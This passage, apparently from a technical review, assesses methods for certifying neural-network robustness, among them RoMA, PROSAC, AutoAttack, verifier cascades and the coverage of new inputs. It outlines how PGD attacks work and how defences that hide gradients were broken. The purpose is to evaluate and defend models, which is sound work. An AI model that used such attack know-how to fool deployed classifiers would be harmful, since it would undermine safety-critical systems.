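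Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a VGG-16 network. Fewer than 13% of the images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. The second experiment took 37 minutes, and its estimated failure rates averaged 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. Levy and Katz suggest that an engineer could use such differences to require more robustness from a traffic-sign classifier on stop signs than on parking signs. These averages exclude the tenth of images for which RoMA gave no result, and those images may well behave differently.

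### Extrapolating to rare failures

RoMA is useful for very low failure rates only if the normal curve is accurate far beyond the observed scores. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) provides the best available check by comparing RoMA with an algorithm called Exact Count. Exact Count repeatedly divides the input region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe volume. On six small networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percentage point of the exact answer.

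The six networks had failure rates between 10.6% and 95%, however, so the comparison did not test rare failures. At such rates, counting failures in 10,000 samples would usually get within 1 percentage point too, without needing the normal curve. The result for the network with the fewest failures is also a little worrying, because RoMA's estimate was too low, at 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%. For networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, RoMA gave failure rates of about 1% to 3% in under 16 minutes. Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, so nobody knows how accurate those estimates are.

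The same work tested two language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the perturbations replaced words with similar ones, the scores were not normally distributed for 18% of sentences with one model and 25% with the other. When the perturbations replaced single characters to imitate typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates for typing errors were still within 0.2 points of the results from trying every replacement, but failures were again common, at around 6%.

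Passing the Anderson–Darling test means only that the sample showed no clear departure from a normal curve. It doesn't guarantee that RoMA's scores are sound, although Levy and Katz say it does. Suppose the model is confidently wrong in 0.01% of the ball and its scores are normally distributed everywhere else. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the bad region. RoMA could then fit a curve that implies a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, when the true rate is 100,000 times as high. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system.

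Small errors in the fit matter too. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold about six standard deviations above the mean. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the estimate, which is quite possible with 1,000 samples, the true rate is more than five times as high.

An engineer can reasonably use RoMA to compare models or find weak classes. To support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ or less, they would need separate evidence about the tail of the distribution. The obvious way to get it is to draw millions of samples, which RoMA was meant to avoid.

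### Averaging over a category

gRoMA extends the method from single images to whole categories. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, took 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category, ran RoMA on the ones that the network classified correctly, and averaged the scores. Here the score is the probability that a random perturbation changes the model's confidence in the category by less than a set amount. Aeroplanes scored highest, at 99.91%, and cats and ships lowest, at 99.52%. The aeroplane images all showed one type of airliner, the Airbus A320-200, so that figure may not hold for other aeroplanes.

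The tool also calculates the chance that an average is off by more than 5 percentage points, which is less than 0.16% for ships, the worst category. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that the scores can never cross. Levy and colleagues set the limits at five standard deviations either side of the mean, but they estimated the standard deviation from the sample, and a new image's score could fall outside those limits. The only certain limits are 0 and 1, and with those, 100 images give no useful bound. About 920 images per category would give 99% confidence that the average is not more than 5 points too high.

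A margin of 5 points is very wide. A measured score of 99.52% would be compatible with a true score of 94.52%, which means more than one failure in every 20 perturbations.

### Probably approximately global robustness

The methods so far sample perturbations. Another approach samples inputs, measures the robust radius around each one, and bounds how often a new input will have a small radius. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) does this for every level of the model's confidence at once.

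Suppose the smallest radius is 0.02 among the sampled inputs that the model classifies with at least 90% confidence. With the stricter settings that Blohm and colleagues use, the theorem then gives 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of new inputs classified with at least 90% confidence have a radius below 0.02. The new inputs must come from the same distribution as the sample, and the model must classify at least 1% of all inputs with at least 90% confidence.

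The proof plots each input as a point on a plane, with its radius and the model's confidence as coordinates. The counterexamples to "confidence at least κ implies radius at least ρ" fill one corner region of the plane. A large enough random sample is very likely to be an ε-net, meaning that every such region whose probability is at least ε contains at least one sampled point. If the sample is an ε-net, any such region without a sampled point has probability below ε. Dividing ε by the share of inputs with confidence at least κ gives the bound, which is 10⁻⁴/0.01 = 1% in the example.

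The required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, because corner regions have a simple shape. The stricter settings require 989,534 inputs, and looser ones, with a bound of 5% instead of 1%, require 31,635. For a single confidence level and radius chosen in advance, about 46,000 inputs with no counterexample would be enough to rule out a region of probability 10⁻⁴, so covering every combination of confidence level and radius takes about 21 times as many.

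The meaning of the bound also depends on how the radius is measured. For the larger samples, Blohm and colleagues used an attack and recorded the distance to the first adversarial example it found. The true radius may be smaller, so the result predicts how new inputs will fare against that attack, not whether they are robust. For the smaller samples, they used a verifier, which gives proven lower bounds on the radius. In both cases, the radius measures how stable the model's prediction is, not whether the prediction is correct.

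They tested the method on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. In 211 of 230 runs, the bounds were consistent with what they measured on 10,000 separate test images. They attribute most of the 19 exceptions to a few unrepresentative splits of the data. Without those splits, there are 5 exceptions in 180 runs, which is closer to the 1% that the theorem allows. However, excluding the splits after seeing the results biases the comparison in the method's favor.

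The bigger problem is that the samples were not independent new images. The datasets are far too small for that, so Blohm and colleagues added random noise to held-out images until they had enough. They also prove a version of the theorem for a sample from a slightly different distribution. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the two distributions, the bound becomes

(ε + Λ) / (p − Λ)

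where p is the minimum share of confident inputs. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and p = 0.01, a difference of Λ = 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%. At Λ = 0.005 the bound exceeds 100% and says nothing. Only differences that affect the radius or the confidence matter, so the effective Λ may be small, but an engineer would have to justify that for the system in question.

### Testing against a named attack

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also makes a claim about new inputs, but only for one named attack with a fixed radius. Most attacks have settings, such as the number and size of their steps. PROSAC tests whether the attack's success rate on new inputs stays below a limit α whichever of the listed settings the attacker picks.

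PROSAC tests the hypothesis that at least one attack setting succeeds on more than α of inputs. For each setting, it runs the attack on a set of independent labelled images and calculates a p-value, which is small when the observed success rate is lower than would be likely if the hypothesis were true. It declares the model safe only if the largest p-value over all settings is at most ζ, so an unsafe model passes with probability at most ζ. Trying every setting would be slow, so a search algorithm looks for the one with the largest p-value.

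Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, with α = 10% and ζ = 5%, so a model passes if the attack's best setting succeeds on no more than about 80 of the images. They tested nine models against two attacks that use the model's gradients and two that only query the model. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type, and transformers did better than convolutional networks. Adversarially trained models were generally safer but less accurate on unaltered images.

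The PROSAC paper acknowledges that its test limits only the chance of passing an unsafe model, so it may fail many safe ones. For a safety case, a more serious limitation is that a model can pass against all four attacks and fail against a fifth. An attack success rate of up to 10% is also far too high for most safety-critical uses, and reducing this limit, α, to 0.1% would take about 3,000 images even if no attack succeeded. An attack also counts as successful only if the model classified the original image correctly. A model that got every image wrong would therefore have an attack success rate of zero and pass, so a safety case should report the model's ordinary accuracy alongside its PROSAC result.

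## Combining attacks and proofs into one result

Attacks search directly for the rare errors that random sampling can miss. They can show that some points in D are not robust, and proofs can show that others are. A combined result therefore needs both, along with the number of points that neither could settle.

### How a gradient attack searches the ball

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l-infinity radius X, it works as follows:

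1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute how the model's loss would change if each input number changed slightly.
3. Move every number by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a number is now more than X from its original value, move it back to the edge of the ball. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the model gets the new input wrong. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

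*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, uses a radius of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 100 repetitions. Four steps can get from the centre to the edge, so the tool uses most of the repetitions to try different combinations of changes.

The small network from earlier has margin ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1. Near the point (1, 0), the margin falls only if x₁ falls. With X = 0.6 and a step of 0.2, an attack that lowers the margin moves x₁ from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4, where the margin is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. With X = 0.4, the projection stops x₁ at 0.6, where the margin is still 0.2. No attack can succeed with X = 0.4, because the true radius is 0.5.

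An attack can also fail when a counterexample exists. The other small network had margin 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and its true radius around (0, 0) is 0.75. At X = 0.8, every point on the right-hand edge of the ball is a counterexample. But in the left-hand quarter of the ball both units are inactive, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. A random start fails a quarter of the time, and five independent starts all fail about once in a thousand attempts.

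### Why AutoAttack replaced single attacks

Real networks have flat regions too. If a model is extremely confident, its loss can be so close to zero that the computed gradient rounds to zero. A badly chosen step size can also make PGD fail. Since developers usually ran the attacks on their own defences, a weak attack made their results look better.

AutoAttack, from 2020, removes most of these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings:

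- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a different loss, which does not flatten when the model is very confident.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches another class.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the model's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, so adding an attack cannot raise the score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) demonstrates this with 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the model classifies correctly. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct (58%), APGD-CE leaves 27 (54%), and adding APGD-DLR leaves 26 (52%). On the leaderboard, the same model scores 59.53% under all four attacks. That figure is higher only because the 50-image sample is very small, with a standard error of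 about 7 percentage points.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, but researchers do not always run it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images, which gave scores about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. A report should therefore state the suite's settings as well as its name.

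### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many defences of the late 2010s withstood PGD because they made gradients useless, and researchers later broke them with attacks that worked around this. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Athalye and colleagues with identifying the pattern, which they called obfuscated gradients. They distinguished three causes: operations with no usable gradient, randomness in the model, and gradients that vanish or explode. Their workarounds included replacing an operation that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient (BPDA), and averaging gradients over the model's randomness.

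Reviewers still miss this mistake. SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, appeared robust because of a bug in its evaluation code. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) shows that fixing one line reduces SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's developers then added a new component, but that version had a second bug, and changing one more line reduced its robust accuracy to below the baseline.

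AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov et al. (2025) built a randomised ensemble of models that scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack suite. An adaptive attack, designed around the particular defence, reduced that to 18.2%. They built the ensemble to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack, not as a serious defence.

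A smaller error can reverse a ranking. MeanSparse adds an operation to a finished model that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack it improved three models on the RobustBench leaderboards, but under a stronger attack using BPDA all three scored below the models they were based on:

| Original model | Original score | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
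|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The leaderboard sorts by the best known figure, the lowest score from any accepted evaluation. Copying the AutoAttack column instead will sometimes overstate robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

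### Current scores under attack

The leaderboard's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71% at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and 84.97% at an l2 radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, it is 42.66% at 8/255. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so a better model may exist elsewhere.

Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The last column gives the robust models' average loss of ordinary accuracy.

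| Dataset and radius | Models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average under AutoAttack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

### Bounds from opposite sides

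Attacks and proofs give bounds on the same quantity. If an attack breaks an image with a change of size 0.047, the image's true radius is below 0.047. If a verifier proves the image robust at 0.031, the true radius is at least 0.031. At a fixed X, the same reasoning applies to the whole dataset:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Suppose D has 1,000 points. The model is provably robust at 620 of them and misclassifies 250, either unperturbed or under a known perturbation. The other 130 are unresolved because the model classifies them correctly and no attack has succeeded, but they have not been proved robust. The true robust accuracy on D is therefore between 62%, if none of the 130 is robust, and 75%, if all of them are. These figures are bounds, not a confidence interval, and they give no reason to think the midpoint is more likely than the ends.

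A developer who drops the 130 unresolved points can report that 620 of the remaining 870, or 71.3%, are robust. Applying that figure to the whole dataset assumes that unresolved points are robust as often as resolved ones. There is no reason to expect this, because the unresolved points are not a random sample but the ones where the attack failed and the proof was hard.

Dropping unresolved points from the total also rewards weak testing. Suppose an attack found 150 of the counterexamples, and those points would have been unresolved without it. A developer who skipped the attack could then report 620 out of 720, or 86.1%, for the same model. If the unresolved points stay in the total, skipping the attack only widens the range, to between 62% and 90%.

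The width of the range depends heavily on how developers trained the network. The table uses figures from RobustBench for a small verifiable network from 2020, and from De Palma for the student and teacher networks described earlier.

| CIFAR-10 network | l-infinity radius | Ordinary accuracy | Proved | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small verifiable network | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
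| Student, average of six | 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% | 36.40% |
| Student, average of six | 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| Teacher, trained on attacks | 8/255 | 78.16% | 0.0% | 41.62% |
| Teacher, trained on attacks | 2/255 | 88.23% | 1.2% | 73.26% |

Only about 40 of 10,000 test images are unresolved for the small verifiable network, while the true figure for the teacher at 8/255 could be almost any value up to 41.62%.

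Both bounds have to come from the same images. De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images for the teachers. In that comparison, one student network on TinyImageNet has a certified accuracy of 32.6% on those 500 images but 32.30% accuracy under attack on the full test set, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images.

### The combined procedure

The cheapest way to get all three counts is to run the fast methods first and pass on only the points they can't settle. The 1,000 points above might go through the stages like this:

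| Stage | Points entering | Proved | Wrong or broken | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the unaltered inputs | 1,000 | – | 80 | 920 |
| Attack | 920 | – | 150 | 770 |
| Try interval and linear bounds | 770 | 480 | – | 290 |
| Run a complete verifier, ten minutes per point | 290 | 140 | 20 | 130 |

The complete verifier takes at most 48 hours for 290 points, compared with up to 167 hours for all 1,000. Attacking first also avoids wasting time on points for which no proof exists.

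The report then gives 620 points as proved robust, 250 as failed and 130 as unresolved. It should split the 250 failures into 80 misclassified points and 170 with a counterexample, because the two groups need different repairs. It should also list the unresolved points by class. If 60 of the 130 are stop signs, those should get more verification time than the other 70.

Someone should re-run every counterexample on the actual model and check that it lies inside the ball. Rounding complicates this check because it differs between software. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a tiny amount. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the ball, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the limits. If the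 model's output then misses the condition for a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool isn't penalized, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

### Cascading Robustness Verification

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) study the middle of this procedure, where several incomplete verifiers run one after another. Their cascade starts with a fast verifier based on linear bounds. Images that it can't prove robust go to a much slower verifier based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that usually gives tighter bounds. An image counts as robust if either verifier proves it is, so the cascade certifies at least as many images as the better verifier would alone.

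The slow verifier also saves time by first solving a simplified problem that leaves out some constraints. It adds them back only if the proof fails. A faster variant skips any step that improved the bound by less than 5% in a trial.

The tests used two MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units. LP-NN was trained with the same kind of linear bound that the fast verifier uses, and Grad-NN was trained with a different bound.

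| Network and l-infinity radius | Linear verifier | Semidefinite verifier | Cascade | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN, 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Grad-NN, 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| LP-NN, 0.1 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| LP-NN, 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 78% |

The linear verifier does far better on the network trained for it, so a low score from one verifier may reflect a mismatch with the training method. The second row is the best argument for a cascade, because the two verifiers proved 14% and 22% of images separately and 36% together, which means that no image was proved by both. In theory the tighter verifier should have proved every image that the linear one did, but its solver often failed to reach an answer. In both LP-NN rows the cascade's result matches the attack's, so no images are left unresolved.

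At radius 0.1, the semidefinite verifier alone took an average of 329 minutes per image. The cascade reduced this to 191 minutes for Grad-NN and 59 for LP-NN, and the faster variant reduced it to 111 and 35. The basic cascade's reported times match the semidefinite verifier's average multiplied by the share of images that the linear verifier left unproved, so its savings of 42% and 82% are the shares that the linear verifier proved. This assumes the remaining images take no longer than average, but they may well be slower.

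Adding constraints in stages doesn't always help. For Grad-NN at radius 0.25, it raised the average time from 134 to 177 minutes. The two simplified versions of the problem took about 18 and 66 minutes per image and together proved only 22% of images robust, so most images also needed the full version.

The savings are also relative to a very slow baseline, which took more than five hours per image on a small network. The best tools in the 2026 competition often settled queries about much larger networks within two minutes. Maleki and Adibi did not include a complete verifier or test any dataset other than MNIST. Trying quick methods first should also help with faster tools, but may not save as much as 90%.

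Their algorithm also labels an image "non-robust" if every verifier fails to prove it robust. An incomplete verifier can fail on a robust image, so these images should count as unresolved in a safety argument until an attack breaks them. Running the attack first would also reduce computation. For Grad-NN at radius 0.25, PGD broke 58% of images and the linear verifier proved 14% robust, so only 28% would have needed the slow verifier instead of 86%.

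The theorem assumes that all the verifiers are sound, so it leaves out a drawback of combining them. If one tool has a bug that produces false proofs, the cascade accepts every one of them. For the most important points, an engineer may prefer to require proofs from two independent tools, even though this lowers the certified count.

### The Confiance.ai process

Many industrial models never reach the verification stages. Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI in industry, has a process for both formal and empirical assessment. Awadid and Robert describe the empirical part in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. They say that formal verification may not be feasible if the model is too complex or has no formal specification. Feasibility also depends on whether the tools support the type of model, how many dimensions the data has, and whether formal proofs are acceptable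 as evidence.

The process starts from a requirement that states how far the model's performance may deviate under a perturbation of a given intensity. An engineer then:

1. collects the type of task, the type of data and the perturbations to test;
2. chooses a tool that supports them;
3. applies the perturbation to the test set and measures the model's performance;
4. compares the result with performance on the unaltered test set.

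If the deviation is within the limit, the model meets the requirement. If the deviation is slightly over the limit, the engineer reduces the intensity until the model passes, or continues down to zero to map the whole range. If it is far over, the engineer stops and reports the failure.

For example, suppose a weld inspection model is 96% accurate and is required to lose at most 2 percentage points when the camera blurs the image by 3 pixels. It loses 2.5 points at 3 pixels but only 1.8 at 2 pixels. The developers can report that the model tolerates 2 pixels of blur, but they must also report that it failed the original requirement. Otherwise, they could get around the requirement by reducing the blur until the model passed.

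Step 4 compares averages, so it can hide changes in individual answers. A loss of 2 points may mean that answers became wrong on 2% of images, or that they became wrong on 5% and right on another 3%. Counting the images that were classified correctly before and incorrectly afterwards avoids this, and the combined procedure also requires that count.

The supporting tools are strongest on accidental faults. They simulate camera vibration, poor focus, electrical noise and lost lines of pixels, and some work on time series. For deliberate attacks, Awadid and Robert name PGD, DeepFool and NewtonFool, which all rely on gradients. A model whose gradients are masked could therefore pass even if it isn't robust, so adding Square Attack or the whole AutoAttack suite would be sensible. Confiance.ai's partners have tried the process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection, but the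 results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it finds problems.

### When attacks are the only evidence

A successful attack refutes a claim of robustness. Using failed attacks to support one is harder to justify, but a developer whose model is too large to verify may have no alternative, unless they have the resources to run a smoothed version.

The case is strongest for conventional networks. Croce and colleagues accept a defence on their leaderboard only if it generally has non-zero gradients, uses no randomness and doesn't solve an optimisation problem while classifying. They say that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, although some, such as randomised smoothing, come with guarantees.

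The CIFAR-10 leaderboard supports this distinction. For eleven adversarially trained networks of conventional design, the developers ran another attack besides AutoAttack, and it lowered the scores by at most 0.13 percentage points. Stronger attacks on less conventional designs lowered the score by 2 to 3 points for MeanSparse, 7 points for a defence based on differential equations, and 11 points for one that replaced the usual activation function.

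Where both bounds are available, attack results also tend to be close to the true value. The gap between the bounds was 0.4 points for the small verifiable network in the earlier table, and LP-NN had no gap at two of the four radii tested. But those networks were trained to be verifiable, which may also make attacks on them more accurate. The same check is impossible for a model that no verifier can handle.

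An empirical claim is therefore reasonable if the model is of a conventional design, the full standard suite has been run at several radii, and people who know how the model works have tried to break it with adaptive attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which shows how quickly performance falls. Another useful check is whether an attack that uses only the model's outputs does better than one that uses gradients. The gradient attack has more information, so if it does worse, that is a sign of hidden gradients. *Auto-ART* automatically checks for large differences between the two.

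Even then, the result is only an upper bound. For the top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the listed attacks failed to break 7,371 of 10,000 test images at 8/255. Without proofs, none of these images is guaranteed to be robust. A safety case can record which attacks failed, when, and with how much computation, but this evidence doesn't show that no adversarial example exists or that a new attack will fail too. If the system's safety depends on there being no adversarial examples, it needs a model small enough to verify or a safeguard that works when the model is wrong.

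## How much the result says about new inputs

A robustness result covers balls around the points of D, but a deployed system receives new inputs. The most direct way to extend the result to them is to argue that each will lie inside one of the balls. Suppose the model is right at every point within R of a point x in D, and a new input z with the same label is at distance s from x. If s is less than R, the model classifies z correctly and keeps doing so under any further change smaller than R − s. If s is greater than R, the result for x does not cover z.

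### Distances to the nearest known image

In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) measured such distances to study privacy attacks. They split each dataset into training and validation sets and found the training image most similar to each validation image. The table converts their average squared differences to a scale on which pixel values run from 0 to 1.

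| Dataset | Typical difference per pixel value | Typical l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, at 32 by 32 pixels | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 9.9 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces), at 64 by 64 pixels | 0.17 | 19.3 |

Researchers usually certify CIFAR-10 classifiers at l2 radii of 0.5 or less, so a typical new image is about 20 times as far away as the certificate covers. Even randomised smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 3.8. New images are also too far away in l-infinity distance. If two images typically differ by 0.18 per value, at least one value differs by 0.18 or more, which is almost six times the usual radius of 8/255.

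Larger balls would not solve the problem. A classifier could be robust around every CIFAR-10 training image only up to a radius of 0.106, half the smallest gap between classes, and a typical new image is farther than that from the nearest training image.

Yang and colleagues also found that no CIFAR-10 test image was within 0.220 of a training image from another class. A test image inside a ball of the usual size would therefore get the right label, but few test images fall inside one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, point out that a wide gap between classes doesn't guarantee that a new image is close to its own class. They gave each test image the label of the nearest training image in l-infinity distance, and the label was wrong for 21% of test images on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. (Their table labels these figures as accuracies, but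 their text treats them as error rates, which is much more plausible.) If the balls around CIFAR-10 training images were enlarged equally until one reached a new image, that ball would usually have the wrong label.

### Why more data does not fill the gaps

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) gives conditions under which a sample covers a distribution. Suppose N balls of radius r/2 contain all but a small share of the probability, and each ball has probability at least β. Two points in the same ball are at most r apart, so once D has a point in every ball, nearly all new inputs lie within r of D. After n independent draws, a given ball is empty with probability at most (1 − β)ⁿ. Summing this bound over all the balls shows that ln(N/δ)/β draws put a point in every ball with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 balls with probability 0.001 each, about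 11,500 draws give 99% confidence.

N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, halving the radius can multiply the number of balls by 2ᵈ. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which helps, but not enough. Even if they varied in only 15 independent ways, reducing the typical distance from 9.9 to 0.5 would take about 20¹⁵, or 3 × 10¹⁹, times as many images.

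*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) applies a similar covering argument to a network's internal features instead of the input pixels. The argument has to exclude some outliers and assumes that balls with different labels are well separated.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of a dataset, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images also lie outside the training set's hull, but much closer to it than images with randomly shuffled pixels do.

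Networks still classify most of these images correctly, so distance from D does not by itself indicate an error. Balestriero and colleagues likewise doubt that whether inputs fall inside or outside the hull is a good indicator of how well a model generalises. A claim about new inputs therefore needs a basis other than coverage.

### Treating D as a random sample

Suppose an engineer draws the dataset D at random from the inputs the system will meet and keeps it out of training. For each point in D, the engineer checks whether the model's output is correct and proven robust within distance X. The share of points that pass, called the certified accuracy, estimates the probability that the next input would pass the same check. The estimate is about robustness within X of the new input, however far that input is from the points in D.

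Hoeffding's inequality puts certified accuracy on n independent points within √(ln(40)/(2n)) of its population value with 95% confidence. For 10,000 points the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so a measured 60% gives a 95% confidence interval of 58.6% to 61.4%. For 1,000 points the margin is 4.3 points. The estimate doesn't identify which new inputs would pass certification.

D has to be held-out data because training adjusts the model to do well on the training points in particular. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy under attack for three robust training methods. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference, but their result applies only to small MNIST networks.

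In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) suggest a reason for such gaps. They used a network's internal features to measure each test image's average distance from its five nearest training images. Attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often on test images farther from the training images. They estimate that about half of CIFAR-10 test images lie in "blind spots", where the model is right but easy to attack.

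*Robustness and Generalization* (2010) connects behaviour near training points to behaviour on new inputs. It calls an algorithm robust if its loss on a new input is close to its loss on a training example in the same cell of a partition of the input space. For such an algorithm, it bounds the gap between the average loss on new inputs and the training loss, but the bound includes a term of about √(1.4K/n) for K cells and n examples. With 50,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is useless once K exceeds about 36,000. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes such bounds as generally not tight, because the number of cells can be very large. A held-out set gives a much tighter estimate.

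Held-out data gives a weaker guarantee if developers use it to choose between models. If they compare 100 models on the same 10,000 points, the margin that covers all of them at once grows from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Dependence between video frames can widen the margin much more. If 10,000 frames come from 50 drives, with 200 from each, only the drives are independent, and the same inequality gives a margin of 19 percentage points.

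The estimate also holds only for the distribution that D came from. Suppose certified accuracy is 60% on daytime images, but 10% of the images the model receives in deployment are taken at night. Overall certified accuracy could then be anything from 54% to 64%, before allowing for sampling error.

Even a mild change in the inputs can make a network much easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues showed this with an MNIST network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3. They reduced the contrast of the test images so that pixel values ran from 0.15 to 0.85 instead of 0 to 1. Accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the success rate of attacks rose from 9.7% to 82%, even though the researchers had lowered the attack radius to 0.21 to match the contrast. Two networks with certified training gave similar results.

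The R − s rule partly explains this. Lowering the contrast changes a pixel's value by up to 0.15, so robustness within 0.3 of the original image guarantees robustness only within 0.15 of the new one. An engineer who monitored only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

### A fresh radius for each input

A system can also compute a certified radius for each input as it arrives, which removes the need for D to resemble that input.

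| | Around D, in advance | Around each input, at run time |
|---|---|---|
| True label | Known | Unknown |
| What the result establishes | How often the model is right throughout the ball | That the answer is the same throughout this ball |
| Needs D to represent the inputs in use | Yes | No |
| Computation | Once | For every input, before the system acts |

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) requires that certification not depend on the true label. Lipschitz certificates are fast enough for run-time use, but most other methods are too slow.

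With the confidence-based bounds of Blohm and colleagues, a system can instead look up a radius from the model's confidence, which takes less computation. But the lookup doesn't prove that the model is robust within that radius of an individual image. For one CIFAR-10 network, 55 of 10,000 test images had a smaller radius than the bounds predicted.

The two uses work best together. Suppose the system acts only when the run-time radius is at least X. On 10,000 held-out points, it accepts 7,000 and is right on 6,800 of them. The engineer can estimate that 97% of accepted answers will be right without an attack, as long as the distribution stays the same.

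### When the input is already adversarial

Cullen and colleagues object that a run-time certificate does not show whether someone has already altered the input. Suppose an image is 0.3 from the boundary between two classes, and an attacker moves it 0.5 straight across. The altered image is now 0.2 beyond the boundary, so it can have a certified radius of 0.2 for the wrong class. A system that accepts any input with a certified radius above 0.1 would accept it. Cullen and colleagues note that adversarial inputs may tend to have smaller radii, but no theory guarantees this.

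A system can address much of this objection by accepting only inputs whose certified radius is at least B, the size of the largest change an attacker could make. If it accepts an altered input, the original lies within that input's certified radius, so the model gives both the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the model was already wrong on the original. The share of inputs on which the system accepts a wrong answer therefore can't exceed the model's ordinary error rate, whatever the attacker does within B. In the example, B is 0.5 and the altered image has a radius of 0.2, so the system rejects it.

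Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is bounded in this way, but add that it may still be wrong and the input may still have been attacked. Both points are correct, but an attack that leaves the prediction unchanged has failed, and test accuracy already measures ordinary errors. Their objection is decisive against a system that accepts any positive radius. It is also serious when nobody can justify the bound B, because the mathematics does not prevent an attacker from making a larger change.

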